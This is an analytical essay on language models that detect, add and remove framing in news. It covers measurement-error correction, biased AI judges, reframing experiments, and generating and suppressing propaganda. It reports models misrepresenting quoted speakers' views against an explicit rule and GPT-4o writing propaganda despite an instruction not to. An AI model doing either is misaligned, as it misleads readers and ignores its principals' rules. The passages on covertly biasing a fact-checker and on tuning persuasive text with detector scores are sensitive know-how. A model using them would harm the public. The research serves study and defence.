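| Model | Shift in scores compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Towards both extremes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Towards the centre |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | Towards the centre, but less than Gemini |
| Llama 4 Scout | Slightly to the left |

The main findings held for all five models. A figure such as "55% of MSNBC episodes" is less reliable, because a model that scores episodes closer to the centre will put fewer of them outside the 40 to 60 range.

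The claim that Fox leans further right than MSNBC leans left also depends on where the neutral point is. Ratings from all five models supported the claim, including those from Grok, which other researchers have described as conservative. But the five models and three assistants could still share a neutral point that many Republican viewers would reject. Haider and colleagues make the same point about their own raters.

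Averaging over whole episodes brought the network's scores closer to GPT-4o's. The network reproduced 80% of the variance in GPT-4o's scores on single segments and 95% on whole episodes. The match improved because errors that are too high cancel errors that are too low. But if GPT-4o itself is consistently wrong in one direction, averaging will not remove that error.

### Why more articles don't cure the error

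Suppose two outlets each publish 1,000 articles and slant 200 of them. A detector finds 70% of the slanted articles at each outlet. Its false positive rate is 5% at outlet A and 15% at outlet B, perhaps because outlet B quotes angry politicians more often and the detector flags their words.

| | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted articles | 200 | 200 |
| Slanted articles flagged | 140 | 140 |
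| Other articles flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Reported share | 18% | 26% |

The detector shows a gap of eight points between the outlets when there is none. The usual margin of error is about 3.6 points either way, so the gap would be statistically significant. With 100,000 articles from each outlet, the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points but the gap would still be eight, so the wrong result would look more certain.

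Outlet A's figure is also wrong, at 18% instead of 20%, because the detector missed 60 articles and wrongly flagged 40. Errors in yes-or-no labels cancel only when these two counts are equal. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) warns that even very accurate model labels give biased estimates when a researcher simply averages them.

The correction starts from how the reported share arises. If the true share is s, then

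reported share = recall × s + false positive rate × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives

s = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For outlet A, this is (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 0.20. For outlet B, it is (0.26 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15) = 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.20, so the gap disappears. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges.

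The formula only works if recall is higher than the false positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the result becomes unstable when the two are close. With a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, for example, a one-point error in the reported share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share.

The researcher also needs separate error rates for each outlet. If someone pools the two outlets and uses the average false positive rate of 10% for both, the corrected shares are 13% and 27%, and the false gap grows from 8 points to about 13. Measuring the rates requires people to label a random sample of each outlet's articles, and to do so again when the news or the model changes. The Media Bias Detector's annotators check a random sample of its labels every day, which could provide these rates if the sample were large enough for each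 publisher. The published check of lean used 50 articles, which is too few because they would average five per publisher.

The labelled samples have to be large. If people labelled 100 random articles from outlet B, about 20 would be slanted, and the recall and false positive rate would be rough estimates. The corrected share would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The share of slanted articles among those 100, calculated without the detector, would have a margin of about 8 points.

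A better use of the same sample is to subtract the human share from the model's share on those 100 articles, then subtract the result from the model's share for the whole collection. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. Design-based supervised learning, which Dutta and colleagues used for their refitted formula, applies a similar idea to regressions. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested it on a range of labelling tasks. Uncorrected model labels gave badly biased shares even when the model was more than 70% accurate. Correcting them with 100 human labels per task removed nearly all the bias and gave more precise estimates than the human labels alone. The method needs no assumption about the model's errors. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), it requires only that the researcher know each text's chance of being picked for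 human labelling, and that this chance never be close to zero.

In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) applied this kind of correction to 17.7 million German tweets. They used an open model, Qwen3-32B, to mark tweets that portray someone as an enemy or attack them with contempt, and labelled 1,000 random tweets by hand. They then corrected the model's results for each political camp using only the hand-labelled tweets from that camp.

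| Accounts | Antagonizing tweets, model's labels | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 28.9% | 28.4% |
| Right-leaning | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Not assigned to a camp | 26.8% | 18.9% |

According to the model's labels, left-leaning accounts were about as antagonizing as unassigned ones. After correction for the model's errors, they were nearly ten points more antagonizing, and the gap between right-leaning and left-leaning accounts grew from 17 points to 20. Uneven errors can therefore hide real differences between groups as well as create false ones.

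The corrected share for all tweets is 32.7%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Treating the model's labels as true would have given a margin of 0.02 points, about a hundred times too narrow. The 1,000 hand-labelled tweets alone would have given about 2.9 points, so using the model to label the other 17.7 million barely improved this estimate. The model's labels are more useful for detailed questions, such as which politicians each camp attacks. Pournaki and Olbrich's monthly figures are weaker because they assume the model's error rates stayed the same for more than two years.

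Correction sometimes removes most of a measured gap. In an evaluation unrelated to news, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that the gap between two conditions shrank from 11 points to 3 when each was corrected separately. The interval for the corrected gap ran from −15 to +20.

The television study has a similar problem. Dutta and colleagues corrected their formula but published the stations' shares as the neural network produced them, with margins of error of about 0.1 points. GPT-4o had found 79% of the segments that the assistants judged to reinforce Republican views, but only 62% of those that reinforced Democratic ones, so MSNBC's share is probably underestimated by more than Fox's. A rough correction is to multiply each share by the label's precision and divide by its recall. This raises Fox's share from 70% to about 79% and MSNBC's from 39% to about 54%,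 which narrows the gap from 31 points to 25. The correction assumes that error rates are the same at both stations and that the neural network makes the same mistakes as GPT-4o, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a gap this large is unlikely to disappear.

### What sways the judge

A detector's error rates can differ between outlets because models react to features of a text that are unrelated to the label, such as the wording of a headline. In the Chinese study *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang used 63,926 headlines from three news sites, each coded on a five-step scale of framing intensity. The two highest levels made up 17% of headlines at Jingchu Net, 10% at China News Service and 7% at Xinhua.

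They then tested how models react to such wording. For 30 real and 30 invented events, they wrote five versions of a headline, including a plain one, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, and one with a positive angle. Models from four Chinese families (DeepSeek, MiMo, Dots and LongCat) rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales. A negative verb raised the misleadingness rating by 0.33 to 1.06 points. This increase may be reasonable, as ratings from 20 human raters also rose, by 0.76 points on the real events.

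The severity ratings are harder to defend, because the event was the same each time. The emotional version raised severity by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and the positive version lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. An outlet with a sensational style would therefore seem to report worse events than a more restrained competitor covering the same ones. Totals based only on headlines are the most affected, since the models were much less biased when they also had the article. The study doesn't give confidence intervals, and it can't separate the effects of tone and number because the emotional version changed both.

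Source names can have an even larger effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on 24 topics. Each model rated each statement once with no source and nine times with a source the researchers had assigned, such as "a person from China" or another model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

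When no source was given, the models' agreement with the statements averaged more than 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing the same statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

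A well-known outlet's name could plausibly work the same way, which is a good reason to hide it, as the Media Bias Detector does. Hiding it completely is difficult because television captions, for example, often include the names of hosts and programmes. Dutta and colleagues checked that GPT-4o did equally well on segments broadcast after its training data ended, so it wasn't recalling memorised transcripts. It could still have recognised a host and scored the segment partly by reputation.

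Some researchers deliberately use an outlet's reputation, as reflected in a model's training data. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) describes giving a model only an outlet's web domain and asking which way the outlet leans on 16 policy areas. This takes little work, but it can't show whether an outlet has changed, and the model is likely to repeat whatever people have written about the outlet.

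A model's political leanings can also affect how it labels articles. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) compared three models on the same BBC and *Guardian* coverage of the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. The distribution of political labels depended partly on where each model set the boundaries between them. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which model was closest to a reader's view.

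Choosing the model with the highest accuracy doesn't rule out bias towards one side. In a fact-checking experiment in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to be more lenient towards false claims in one style, such as claims presented as a consensus. They weakened the training penalty for accepting those claims and found settings that left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Someone could bias a news detector in a similar way, deliberately or by accident. The bias might not show up in the detector's overall accuracy, but it would show up in separate error rates for each side.

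### Labels shown to readers

Researchers can catch these errors before publication by having people check a sample of the labels, but a label printed beside an article goes straight to the reader. In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* began adding automated labels to its opinion pieces with a feature called Insights. The newspaper says Insights estimates where a piece falls on the political spectrum, summarises its ideas and adds different views from other sources. The editorial staff doesn't write any of this.

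One of the labelled pieces was a column by Gustavo Arellano about Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles where the Ku Klux Klan held four council seats in the 1920s. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner’s AI Bot Defends KKK* recounts his argument that the city should remember this history. Insights added a note saying that some local accounts treated the Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" rather than "an explicitly hate-driven movement". An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that many readers took this as a defence of the Klan and some cancelled their subscriptions.

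The newspaper removed Insights from the column a day after the feature's debut, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. The newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, said he had seen neither the column nor the note and called the removal a "learning opportunity". But Arellano said the AI "actually got that right", because people in the area had long played down the Klan of the 1920s (AsAmNews, 2025).

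The note's full wording supports him, because it ended by criticising these accounts for minimising the Klan's threat. The main mistake, which an editor would probably have noticed, was presenting the note as a different view next to a column condemning the Klan, where it looked like a rebuttal. A feature that looks for another side to every opinion piece will sometimes find one where most readers think there shouldn't be one.

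Soon-Shiong had also wanted a separate "bias meter", which never launched. In April 2025 the managing editor, Hector Becerra, told staff that the newspaper had "moved on" from it, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. The newspaper continued to use Insights.

There is little evidence on whether labels like these help readers. The Pennsylvania team wanted its dashboard to give the public a more objective way to compare outlets, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Helps Detect Media Bias, Informing Voters and News Consumers*. The team's published checks show that the labels match those of trained annotators, but not whether people who see them judge the news any better. A lean label might make a reader notice slant, or it might give them a reason to dismiss an accurate article from the other side. An experiment that showed the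 labels to some readers and not to others could distinguish these effects. The case for labeling single articles is also weaker than the case for labeling outlets, because random errors can cancel out only across many articles.

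## Rewriting news to add or remove a frame

When a detector highlights "heartless" in the headline about cutbacks, an editor knows which word to reconsider. Someone with the opposite aim can use the same information to make a plain headline harsher. Reframing means changing the frame of a text without changing its facts. Language models can do this in seconds, which takes them from analyzing news to producing it. In the most direct test so far, models rarely removed frames that another model had added, although the comparison is less even than it looks.

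### Putting known frames in and asking for them back out

Most studies of neutralising check whether a rewritten text seems less slanted. They can't show whether the rewriting undid the slant or only made the text blander, because nobody knows exactly what the original slant was. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, avoided this problem by adding the frames first and recording every change.

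Liu took 60 English news articles, brought them to a length of 180 to 260 words and listed six to ten facts in each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, then reframed every article so that one person or organisation in it looked better or worse. It did this in three separate ways:

- It changed the word choice by adding evaluative wording, and left the order of the sentences alone.
- It changed who appears to act, by altering the grammatical subject, the active or passive voice, or how prominently the article attributes a statement. "The minister closed three clinics" could become "Three clinics closed", for instance.
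- It changed the order of information, from moving one item to reorganising the opening and the whole article.

Each kind of change had three strengths, which for word choice meant two, four and six edits. This gave nine versions of each of the 60 articles, or 540 in all. GLM-5.2 was not allowed to add or drop facts or to change names, numbers or causal claims. Every version passed checks that the facts were unchanged and the requested frame was present. The unedited originals served as controls.

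Three other Chinese models then did two tasks. In the first, each model read one article and reported whether it contained one of the three kinds of framing, and in which direction. It was told that the article might contain none. In the second, the same model received the framed article with its own notes and wrote a faithful version with as little framing as possible, without seeing the original.

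| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-Plus | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, macro-F1 over four answers | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Framed articles with type and direction both right | 13% | 13% | 31% |
| Clean articles flagged as framed | 17% | 25% | 75% |
| Framed articles flagged as framed (calculated) | 33% | about 38% | 81% |
| Facts preserved in the rewrite (score from 0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
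| Recorded edits reversed in the rewrite | 4.4% | 6.8% | 5.4% |

The detection scores are very low. DeepSeek and Qwen had a macro-F1 of about 0.24, which is what a program would get on this mix of articles by picking at random among the four answers (no framing, or one of the three kinds). Both did better than chance on word choice and poorly on the rest. Kimi has the best score, but it flagged three-quarters of the clean articles and only a slightly larger share of the framed ones.

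The rewrites kept most of the facts and nearly all of the framing. Across the three models, they reversed 214 of 3,884 recorded edits (5.5%). Recognising the frame correctly helped little. Models reversed 75 of 1,052 edits (7.1%) when they had named both the type and the direction of the frame, compared with 139 of 2,832 (4.9%) when they had not. In one case, DeepSeek correctly noted that the order of information favoured somebody but did not change it.

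Some of the reversals were probably accidental. DeepSeek did not correctly identify any article in which GLM-5.2 had changed who appears to act, yet its rewrites undid 6.1% of those edits. Rewording a sentence will sometimes restore an active verb by chance. If the 4.9% mostly reflects such accidents, recognising the frame added only about two percentage points.

Changes to order were the hardest to repair, with models reversing between 1% and 4% of them. Stronger framing was easier to detect and undo, but even at the highest strength no model reversed more than 9% of edits. When Liu let the models reason at length before answering, the reversal rate rose by 2.5 percentage points for DeepSeek, fell by 2.1 for Qwen and did not change for Kimi.

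### Is removal really harder?

The test doesn't quite show that models are good at slanting news and bad at straightening it, because the two jobs were so different. To slant the articles, GLM-5.2 was told which actor to favour, which method to use and how many edits to make, and its output went through a checking procedure. Liu does not report how many attempts the 540 successes took. The repairing models had one attempt each, with no check or feedback. A newsroom could ask for several rewrites and have someone compare them, and might do much better.

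The repairing models also lacked information. Suppose an article on a budget opens with the clinics that will close and mentions the savings in its fourth paragraph. The text doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 moved the savings down or the reporter wrote it that way, and both orders are defensible. Liu did not require the original wording but doesn't explain how the scoring decides that an edit counts as reversed, so a rewrite that removed the slant another way may have received no credit. The 4 to 7% is therefore probably a low estimate of how much framing the models removed.

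The fact score also deserves some caution. A program calculated it by matching words and numbers against the list of facts, so an accurate paraphrase could lose points. A model that returned the article unchanged would keep its facts but reverse nothing, so very light editing would produce high preservation and low reversal.

Liu tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and no human editors, who might also struggle to restore an article they had never seen. Even with better models, a person removing a frame would have to infer it from the finished text, whereas a person adding one chooses it and can check that it is there. Frames made by omission also leave nothing in the text to edit.

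### Tools that neutralise text

Developers have built tools to neutralise biased news. UnBias-Plus (2026), by Radwan and colleagues, is designed to find, explain and rewrite biased passages. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) describes an earlier system by Kuo and colleagues that used GPT-4o mini. The model's decisions about which paragraphs were biased matched those of human annotators 92.5% of the time. It then revised the text repeatedly to reduce the bias it detected, and human raters found the results less biased than the originals.

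These results are compatible with Liu's, because Kuo and colleagues asked a different question. Raters who see fewer charged words will call a text less biased even if it still opens with the same accusation. A study by Baris Schlicht and colleagues, which Feroz and Kunst also review, found that chatbots editing news often introduced factual errors, altered the meaning in context and made needless style changes that expert editors would not have made. A person therefore needs to compare the rewritten news with the original, which takes up much of the time the tool saves.

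Another approach shows readers how other outlets covered the same event, without rewriting the text. Reiter and Rudisch-Sommer (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Exploring Global Framing Patterns in Climate Disaster News*, built a system that groups reports of one disaster and displays their tone, emphasis and quoted voices side by side. Ten people tried it, and they identified the framing correctly 60% of the time with a single article and every time when comparing two. This is weak evidence because the study was small and had no control group, but comparison does give readers a second version of the story, which Liu's models lacked.

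### Frames that nobody asked for

Many people now get their news from summaries written by language models, and these summaries can be slanted even when no one asks for a slant. A one-sentence summary of a 500-word article leaves out nearly everything, so the choice of what to keep strongly affects how the story is framed.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems ranging from small models such as BART to GPT-4 and Claude. In one example, the human-written summary reported a study finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary of the same article described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" and left out both the animals and the study, making it less informative as well as less neutral.

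The larger models often framed more of their summaries than human writers did. People framed about 53% of political summaries, and nearly all the most capable models exceeded that. People framed 31% of health and science summaries, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Small models framed less, but Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that many of the small models' summaries were too poor to convey any frame. Models trained on the BBC summaries framed 8 to 19 percentage points fewer of their summaries than versions without that training. Models seem able to learn house style from examples, which could help publishers that want framed summaries as well as those that want plain ones.

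Other studies suggest that models also change the politics, emotion and certainty of a text without being asked to. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, had several well-known models summarise 20,344 news articles on five disputed American issues and found a consistent lean towards the Democrats, strongest on gun control and healthcare. *LLMs Enhance Emotional Expression While Maintaining Analytical Depth in News Writing* had 11 models rewrite 3,623 pieces from a Milwaukee local news service and found the rewritten versions more emotional.

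Stating a finding with more or less certainty is a kind of framing that is easy to overlook. *Generics in science communication* compared how people and language models chose to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Among the human participants, 64% preferred wording such as "a study suggests", and 6% chose a bare general statement, such as "exercise improves memory". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement 52% of the time. DeepSeek was close to the human pattern, so not all language models share this tendency.

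### Articles written from quotations

Yoo and Shin gave models more freedom, and the models did more damage. In *Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025), seven models wrote 10,850 news articles on 31 American political topics. For each article, the model received ten interview statements from invented people, with one to nine of the ten on the left. It had to quote at least one statement and keep the meaning of every quotation.

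According to the scoring, 33 to 38% of the quotations ended up with the opposite political leaning to the one the speaker had expressed. All seven models reversed quotations this way, and each moved more of them from right to left than from left to right. The imbalance was small for GPT-4o (52% of the reversed quotations moved left) and large for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (67%). For a newspaper, this is far worse than a loaded adjective because it attributes to someone a view they reject.

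When the ten statements were evenly split, only about 11% of the articles were neutral, ranging from 6.5% to 24% across models. But the prompt had told the models that they were journalists with no obligation to be neutral, so it isn't surprising that most of the articles took sides. Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt did not cause the bias, since the articles did not divide equally into left, neutral and right and the models differed from each other. This evidence shows that the models have different tendencies, but not how they would write if told to be fair, an instruction the study never gave. The finding on quotations is stronger because the models were breaking an explicit rule.

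The study also shows that a model's opinions may not predict the slant of its articles. When Yoo and Shin asked GPT-4o to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing statement, it chose the left-wing one 98% of the time, but 47% of its news articles leaned right.

### The circularity of measuring framing with a model

Nearly all of these figures depend on a language model's judgement. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, a jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano) voted on every summary, including summaries by other OpenAI models. In *Fair or Framed?*, GPT-4o scored the articles of all seven models, including its own. If the judge and the writer classify the same wording as neutral, the judge will miss frames that a person would notice. It may also score an unfamiliar style more harshly.

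*Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) found that models assess the political leaning of their own articles differently from that of other texts. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) had eight models write articles with a specified leaning and then assess those articles without being told their source. The models favoured Democratic positions in their own political articles. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) mainly tests whether nine models' labelling is consistent with their writing. It also measures whether they fall back on a centrist summary when the prompt asks for a political perspective.

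The usual remedy is to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings. Yoo and Shin did this with two human raters and found almost perfect agreement, with a kappa of at least 0.96, but they covered only 150 articles, all on immigration and all by one model. Pastorino and Moosavi had an expert label 320 summaries, with a second expert for doubtful cases. The jury's kappa with these labels was 0.62, which is decent for this task but far too low to treat the jury and the experts as interchangeable.

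They then used the 320 labels to adjust the jury's results. When the jury called a summary framed, the expert agreed 77.8% of the time. When the jury called one unframed, the expert thought it framed 16.3% of the time. So each summary counts as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed summary, and a system's framing rate is the average:

rate = 0.778 × (share flagged) + 0.163 × (share not flagged)

This is better than using the raw votes, but it pulls every system's measured framing rate towards the middle. The published agreement is consistent with a jury that catches roughly 80% of framed summaries and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Such a jury would flag about 32% of the summaries from a system that truly frames 20% of them, and about 68% from a system that frames 80%.

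| True rate | Share the jury flags | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32% | 36% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68% | 58% |

In this example, the true gap of 60 points, between 20% and 80%, shrinks to 22. The fixed weight of 0.778 does not adjust for the drop in precision where framing is rare. The correction for outlet totals would recover the true percentages.

The squeezing can't by itself push large models above the human writers, so it doesn't change the direction of that finding. The more serious doubt is that the adjustment is also applied to human-written summaries, though all 320 expert labels were for summaries written by models. If the jury makes different errors on a BBC journalist's sentence than on GPT-4's, the comparison with people could be off in either direction. A few hundred expert labels on the human summaries would settle this.

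Liu's method partly avoids this problem because its answer key records the actual edits rather than a model's opinion of the finished text. But a model still made the edits, and the frames it added may resemble those that models typically produce.

### What rewritten headlines do to readers

A detector may register a change of frame that makes no difference to readers. Tohidi, Haider and Watts, from the team behind the Media Bias Detector, studied whether reframing affects people in *Rethinking News Framing with Large Language Models* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). According to Reiter and Rudisch-Sommer's summary, changes of tone can significantly influence how readers interpret a report even when its facts stay the same.

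Feroz and Kunst tested whether a model could make liberal headlines more acceptable to conservatives. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten MSNBC opinion headlines, each with its one-line description, that a pilot group of conservatives had trusted least. The first rewrite only replaced charged words with milder synonyms, so that "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". The second could restructure whole sentences to lower the emotional intensity and suit a conservative style of communication. It replaced the direct claim of discrimination with a statement that the policy was "viewed as permitting discrimination".

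In the first experiment, 176 Republicans each read all ten headlines, some in the original wording and some with milder synonyms. They rated the two versions about equally trustworthy, complete and worth considering, and did not find the milder ones less biased. A separate group of conservatives noticed a small difference, but only when they saw both versions side by side, which newspaper readers rarely do.

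The second experiment, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, used the deeper rewrites, which changed conservatives' ratings on every measure. Liberals trusted the rewritten headlines slightly more than the originals.

Feroz and Kunst repeated both experiments with simulated participants. They gave a model each real participant's age, gender, race and attitudes, and it answered in that person's place. The table shows how much the rewriting changed conservatives' average ratings. The simulated ratings in it come from o3-mini, which also did the rewriting.

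| Rating | Synonyms: people | Synonyms: simulated | Reframed: people | Reframed: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives (0 to 6) | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 7) | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story (1 to 7) | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to the perspective (1 to 7) | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

The simulation predicted clear gains from the synonyms, but real readers showed none. For the deeper rewrites, it predicted the right direction but overstated the size of the effect, slightly for trust and more than twofold for bias and completeness. Five other OpenAI models made the same error with the synonyms. Using a newer model did not help, since GPT-5 gave the largest overestimates on three of the four measures in the second experiment.

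The models also wrongly predicted who would respond. All six predicted, on some or all of the measures, that rewriting would work best on people who identified strongly with their political side. Among real readers, strength of identification made no difference, and the effect was largest in people who distrust the media. Three models predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. A publisher that tested rewrites only on simulated readers would have adopted the ineffective synonyms, and anyone tuning persuasive text on simulated audiences faces the same problem.

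The reframing result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for "debiasing" than the paper's title suggests. The instruction to match a conservative style replaces one side's frame with something nearer the other's. It also allowed passive constructions as a way to reduce perceived bias, yet changing grammatical voice was one of the techniques GLM-5.2 used to add frames in Liu's test. A liberal critic could reasonably say that the second rewrite slants the headline by hiding who is responsible.

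The reframing may also have changed the facts. When 88 conservatives compared the original and reframed headlines, they judged that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed 38% of the time. For the synonyms the figure was 24%, which suggests that some people will report a change whatever the edit. Still, "is a license to discriminate" and "viewed as permitting discrimination" make different claims, and readers may have trusted the second more because it makes a weaker claim. Feroz and Kunst found nearly the same effects when they included the raters' scores for similarity of meaning in the analysis, but with only ten headlines, that check can't rule out much.

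The sample was also limited, since all ten headlines came from one liberal outlet and the study did not test conservative headlines on liberal readers. Participants came from an online panel, and 82% of the Republicans in the first experiment had at least a bachelor's degree. The gains were modest, at most 0.41 points on the seven-point scales, and readers gave their ratings right after reading a headline. The study did not measure whether they went on to open the article, remembered it or changed their minds about the policy. Persuasion in chatbot conversations is a separate question that has been studied more.

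### Frames in reader comments

Outside experiments, one sign that a frame has reached readers is that they use it themselves. *Retain or Reframe?* (2025) compared almost 2,800 articles from the *New York Times* and Canada's *Globe and Mail* with about 386,000 comments on them. The researchers trained a classifier to label every sentence with one of nine generic frames or "other". An article's dominant frame was its most common one, if it covered at least 40% of the sentences. The researchers counted only comments that replied directly to an article and stayed on its topic.

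At the *New York Times*, 50.7% of comments had the same dominant frame as the article, compared with 37.3% at the *Globe and Mail*. Commenters who didn't use the dominant frame mostly used a minor one from the same article. Only 5.2% of comments at the *Times* and 11.7% at the *Globe and Mail* used a frame that did not appear in the article.

Political, economic and health frames carried over most often from articles to reader comments. Frames about fairness, cultural identity and public opinion carried over much less often, and the pattern was similar at both newspapers. When commenters introduced a frame of their own, it was often a moral one. Of the *Times* comments with a frame that was new to the discussion, 26.4% were about morality, but morality was the dominant frame of only 0.8% of the corresponding articles.

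These findings don't show that the articles caused the comments' frames. An article on tariffs will attract comments about money however the reporter writes it. The statistical link between an article's frame and its comments' frames was small for some frames and moderate for others. Commenters also aren't typical readers. To separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the subject, a newspaper would have to randomly assign readers to two framings of the same story and compare their comments. Language models can now produce the second version very cheaply.

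## Using a detector's scores to tune persuasive text

A publisher that can generate many versions of a story at little cost can use a detector's score to choose one. The method is the same whether the score measures the strength of a frame, the number of loaded words or the reactions of real readers. The gain depends on how closely the score tracks what the publisher wants.

A publisher that wants slanted articles can use a framing detector fairly directly. If the detector measures how strongly an article stresses public safety, the highest-scoring draft will usually stress it a lot. Changing readers' minds is harder, because the score measures the text rather than its effect on readers.

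### Choosing among twelve drafts

Suppose a model writes 12 drafts of one article, and each would shift its readers' opinions by some unknown average amount. If these amounts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the most persuasive draft will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. A publisher that could identify that draft would on average shift opinions about 3.3 points (1.63 × 2) more than if it picked one at random.

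In practice, the publisher picks the draft with the highest score. That draft is about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean in its score, but only part of this advantage carries over to its effect on readers. The part that carries over is the correlation between the score and the effect:

expected gain = 1.63 × spread × correlation

| Correlation between score and effect | Expected gain with a spread of 2 points |
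|---|---|
| 1 (perfect scorer) | 3.3 points |
| 0.5 | 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 0.3 points |
| 0 | none |
| −0.2 | a loss of 0.7 points |

The last row could apply if readers found the wording that scores highest off-putting.

Improving the scorer helps more than writing more drafts. Going from 12 drafts to 100 raises the multiplier from 1.63 to 2.51, so choosing with a scorer whose correlation is 0.1 would gain 0.5 points instead of 0.3. Raising the correlation to 0.5 with only 12 drafts would raise the gain to 1.6 points. The spread of the drafts' effects matters just as much. Twelve drafts by one model on one subject may be so alike that their effects vary by only half a point, and then even a perfect scorer would gain only 0.8 points.

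Keeping the highest-scoring drafts also favours text that the detector wrongly flags. One of the detectors that Jose and colleagues built treats "our state" as flag-waving, even in a prayer for the state after an earthquake. Another flagged a report that raw sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language.

### Training on preference pairs

Selection leaves the writing model unchanged, so the publisher has to pay for 12 drafts every time. The publisher can instead train the model on preference pairs. Each pair has two texts on the same subject, one marked as preferred, and training makes the model more likely to write the preferred kind and less likely to write the other. A detector can help decide which text to mark as preferred.

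Jose and colleagues used this method to make a model write less propaganda. They first trained a detector for whole articles on 485 propaganda articles and 359 others. They also trained six detectors for single sentences, one each for name calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. They later dropped the results for doubt because that detector agreed poorly with human annotators.

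Next, they extracted the main claim from each of 1,000 news articles, for example that Saudi Arabia planned to cut oil production. They asked several models to write up these claims as propaganda and as ordinary articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 refused to write the propaganda, but three other models complied.

| Model | Flagged when asked for propaganda | Flagged when asked for an ordinary article |
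|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |

Human annotators agreed with the detector on 90 and 93 articles in two batches of 100 written by Llama, so the high rates probably aren't an artefact of the detector. Even with a standing instruction not to write propaganda, GPT-4o still wrote it when the user asked, and the detector flagged 99% of the results.

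Some of the models used rhetorical devices more heavily than human propagandists. GPT-4o used flag-waving three times as often as people did and appeals to fear four times as often, though Llama used name calling only a third as often as people did. Jose and colleagues suggest that the models' emotional language may explain why model-written propaganda persuades people. They cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which 43.5% of people agreed with a claim after reading propaganda by GPT-3, compared with 24.4% of a control group. The experiment doesn't show whether more rhetorical devices would have made the propaganda more persuasive.

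To reduce the propaganda, the researchers paired each propaganda article with an ordinary version written by Llama, and each ordinary article with a propagandistic one. In every pair, the ordinary text was the preferred one. They trained Llama in three ways and asked each resulting model to write propaganda on 250 new claims.

| Training | Articles flagged | Rhetorical devices per article |
|---|---|---|
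| None | 77% | 24.1 |
| Pairs only (DPO) | 28% | 5.3 |
| Preferred texts only (supervised fine-tuning) | 14% | 5.7 |
| Both in one step (ORPO) | 10% | 1.8 |

The ORPO version seems to have learned to write less propaganda, not just to avoid the detector. One annotator judged 49 of 50 of its articles to be free of propaganda, and another judged all 50 to be. The 10% is below the 14.4% that the untrained Llama reached when asked for ordinary articles, though the claims were different. But the tests covered only requests for propaganda, and a model that has learned to avoid strong language might also write weak editorials or unconvincing storm warnings.

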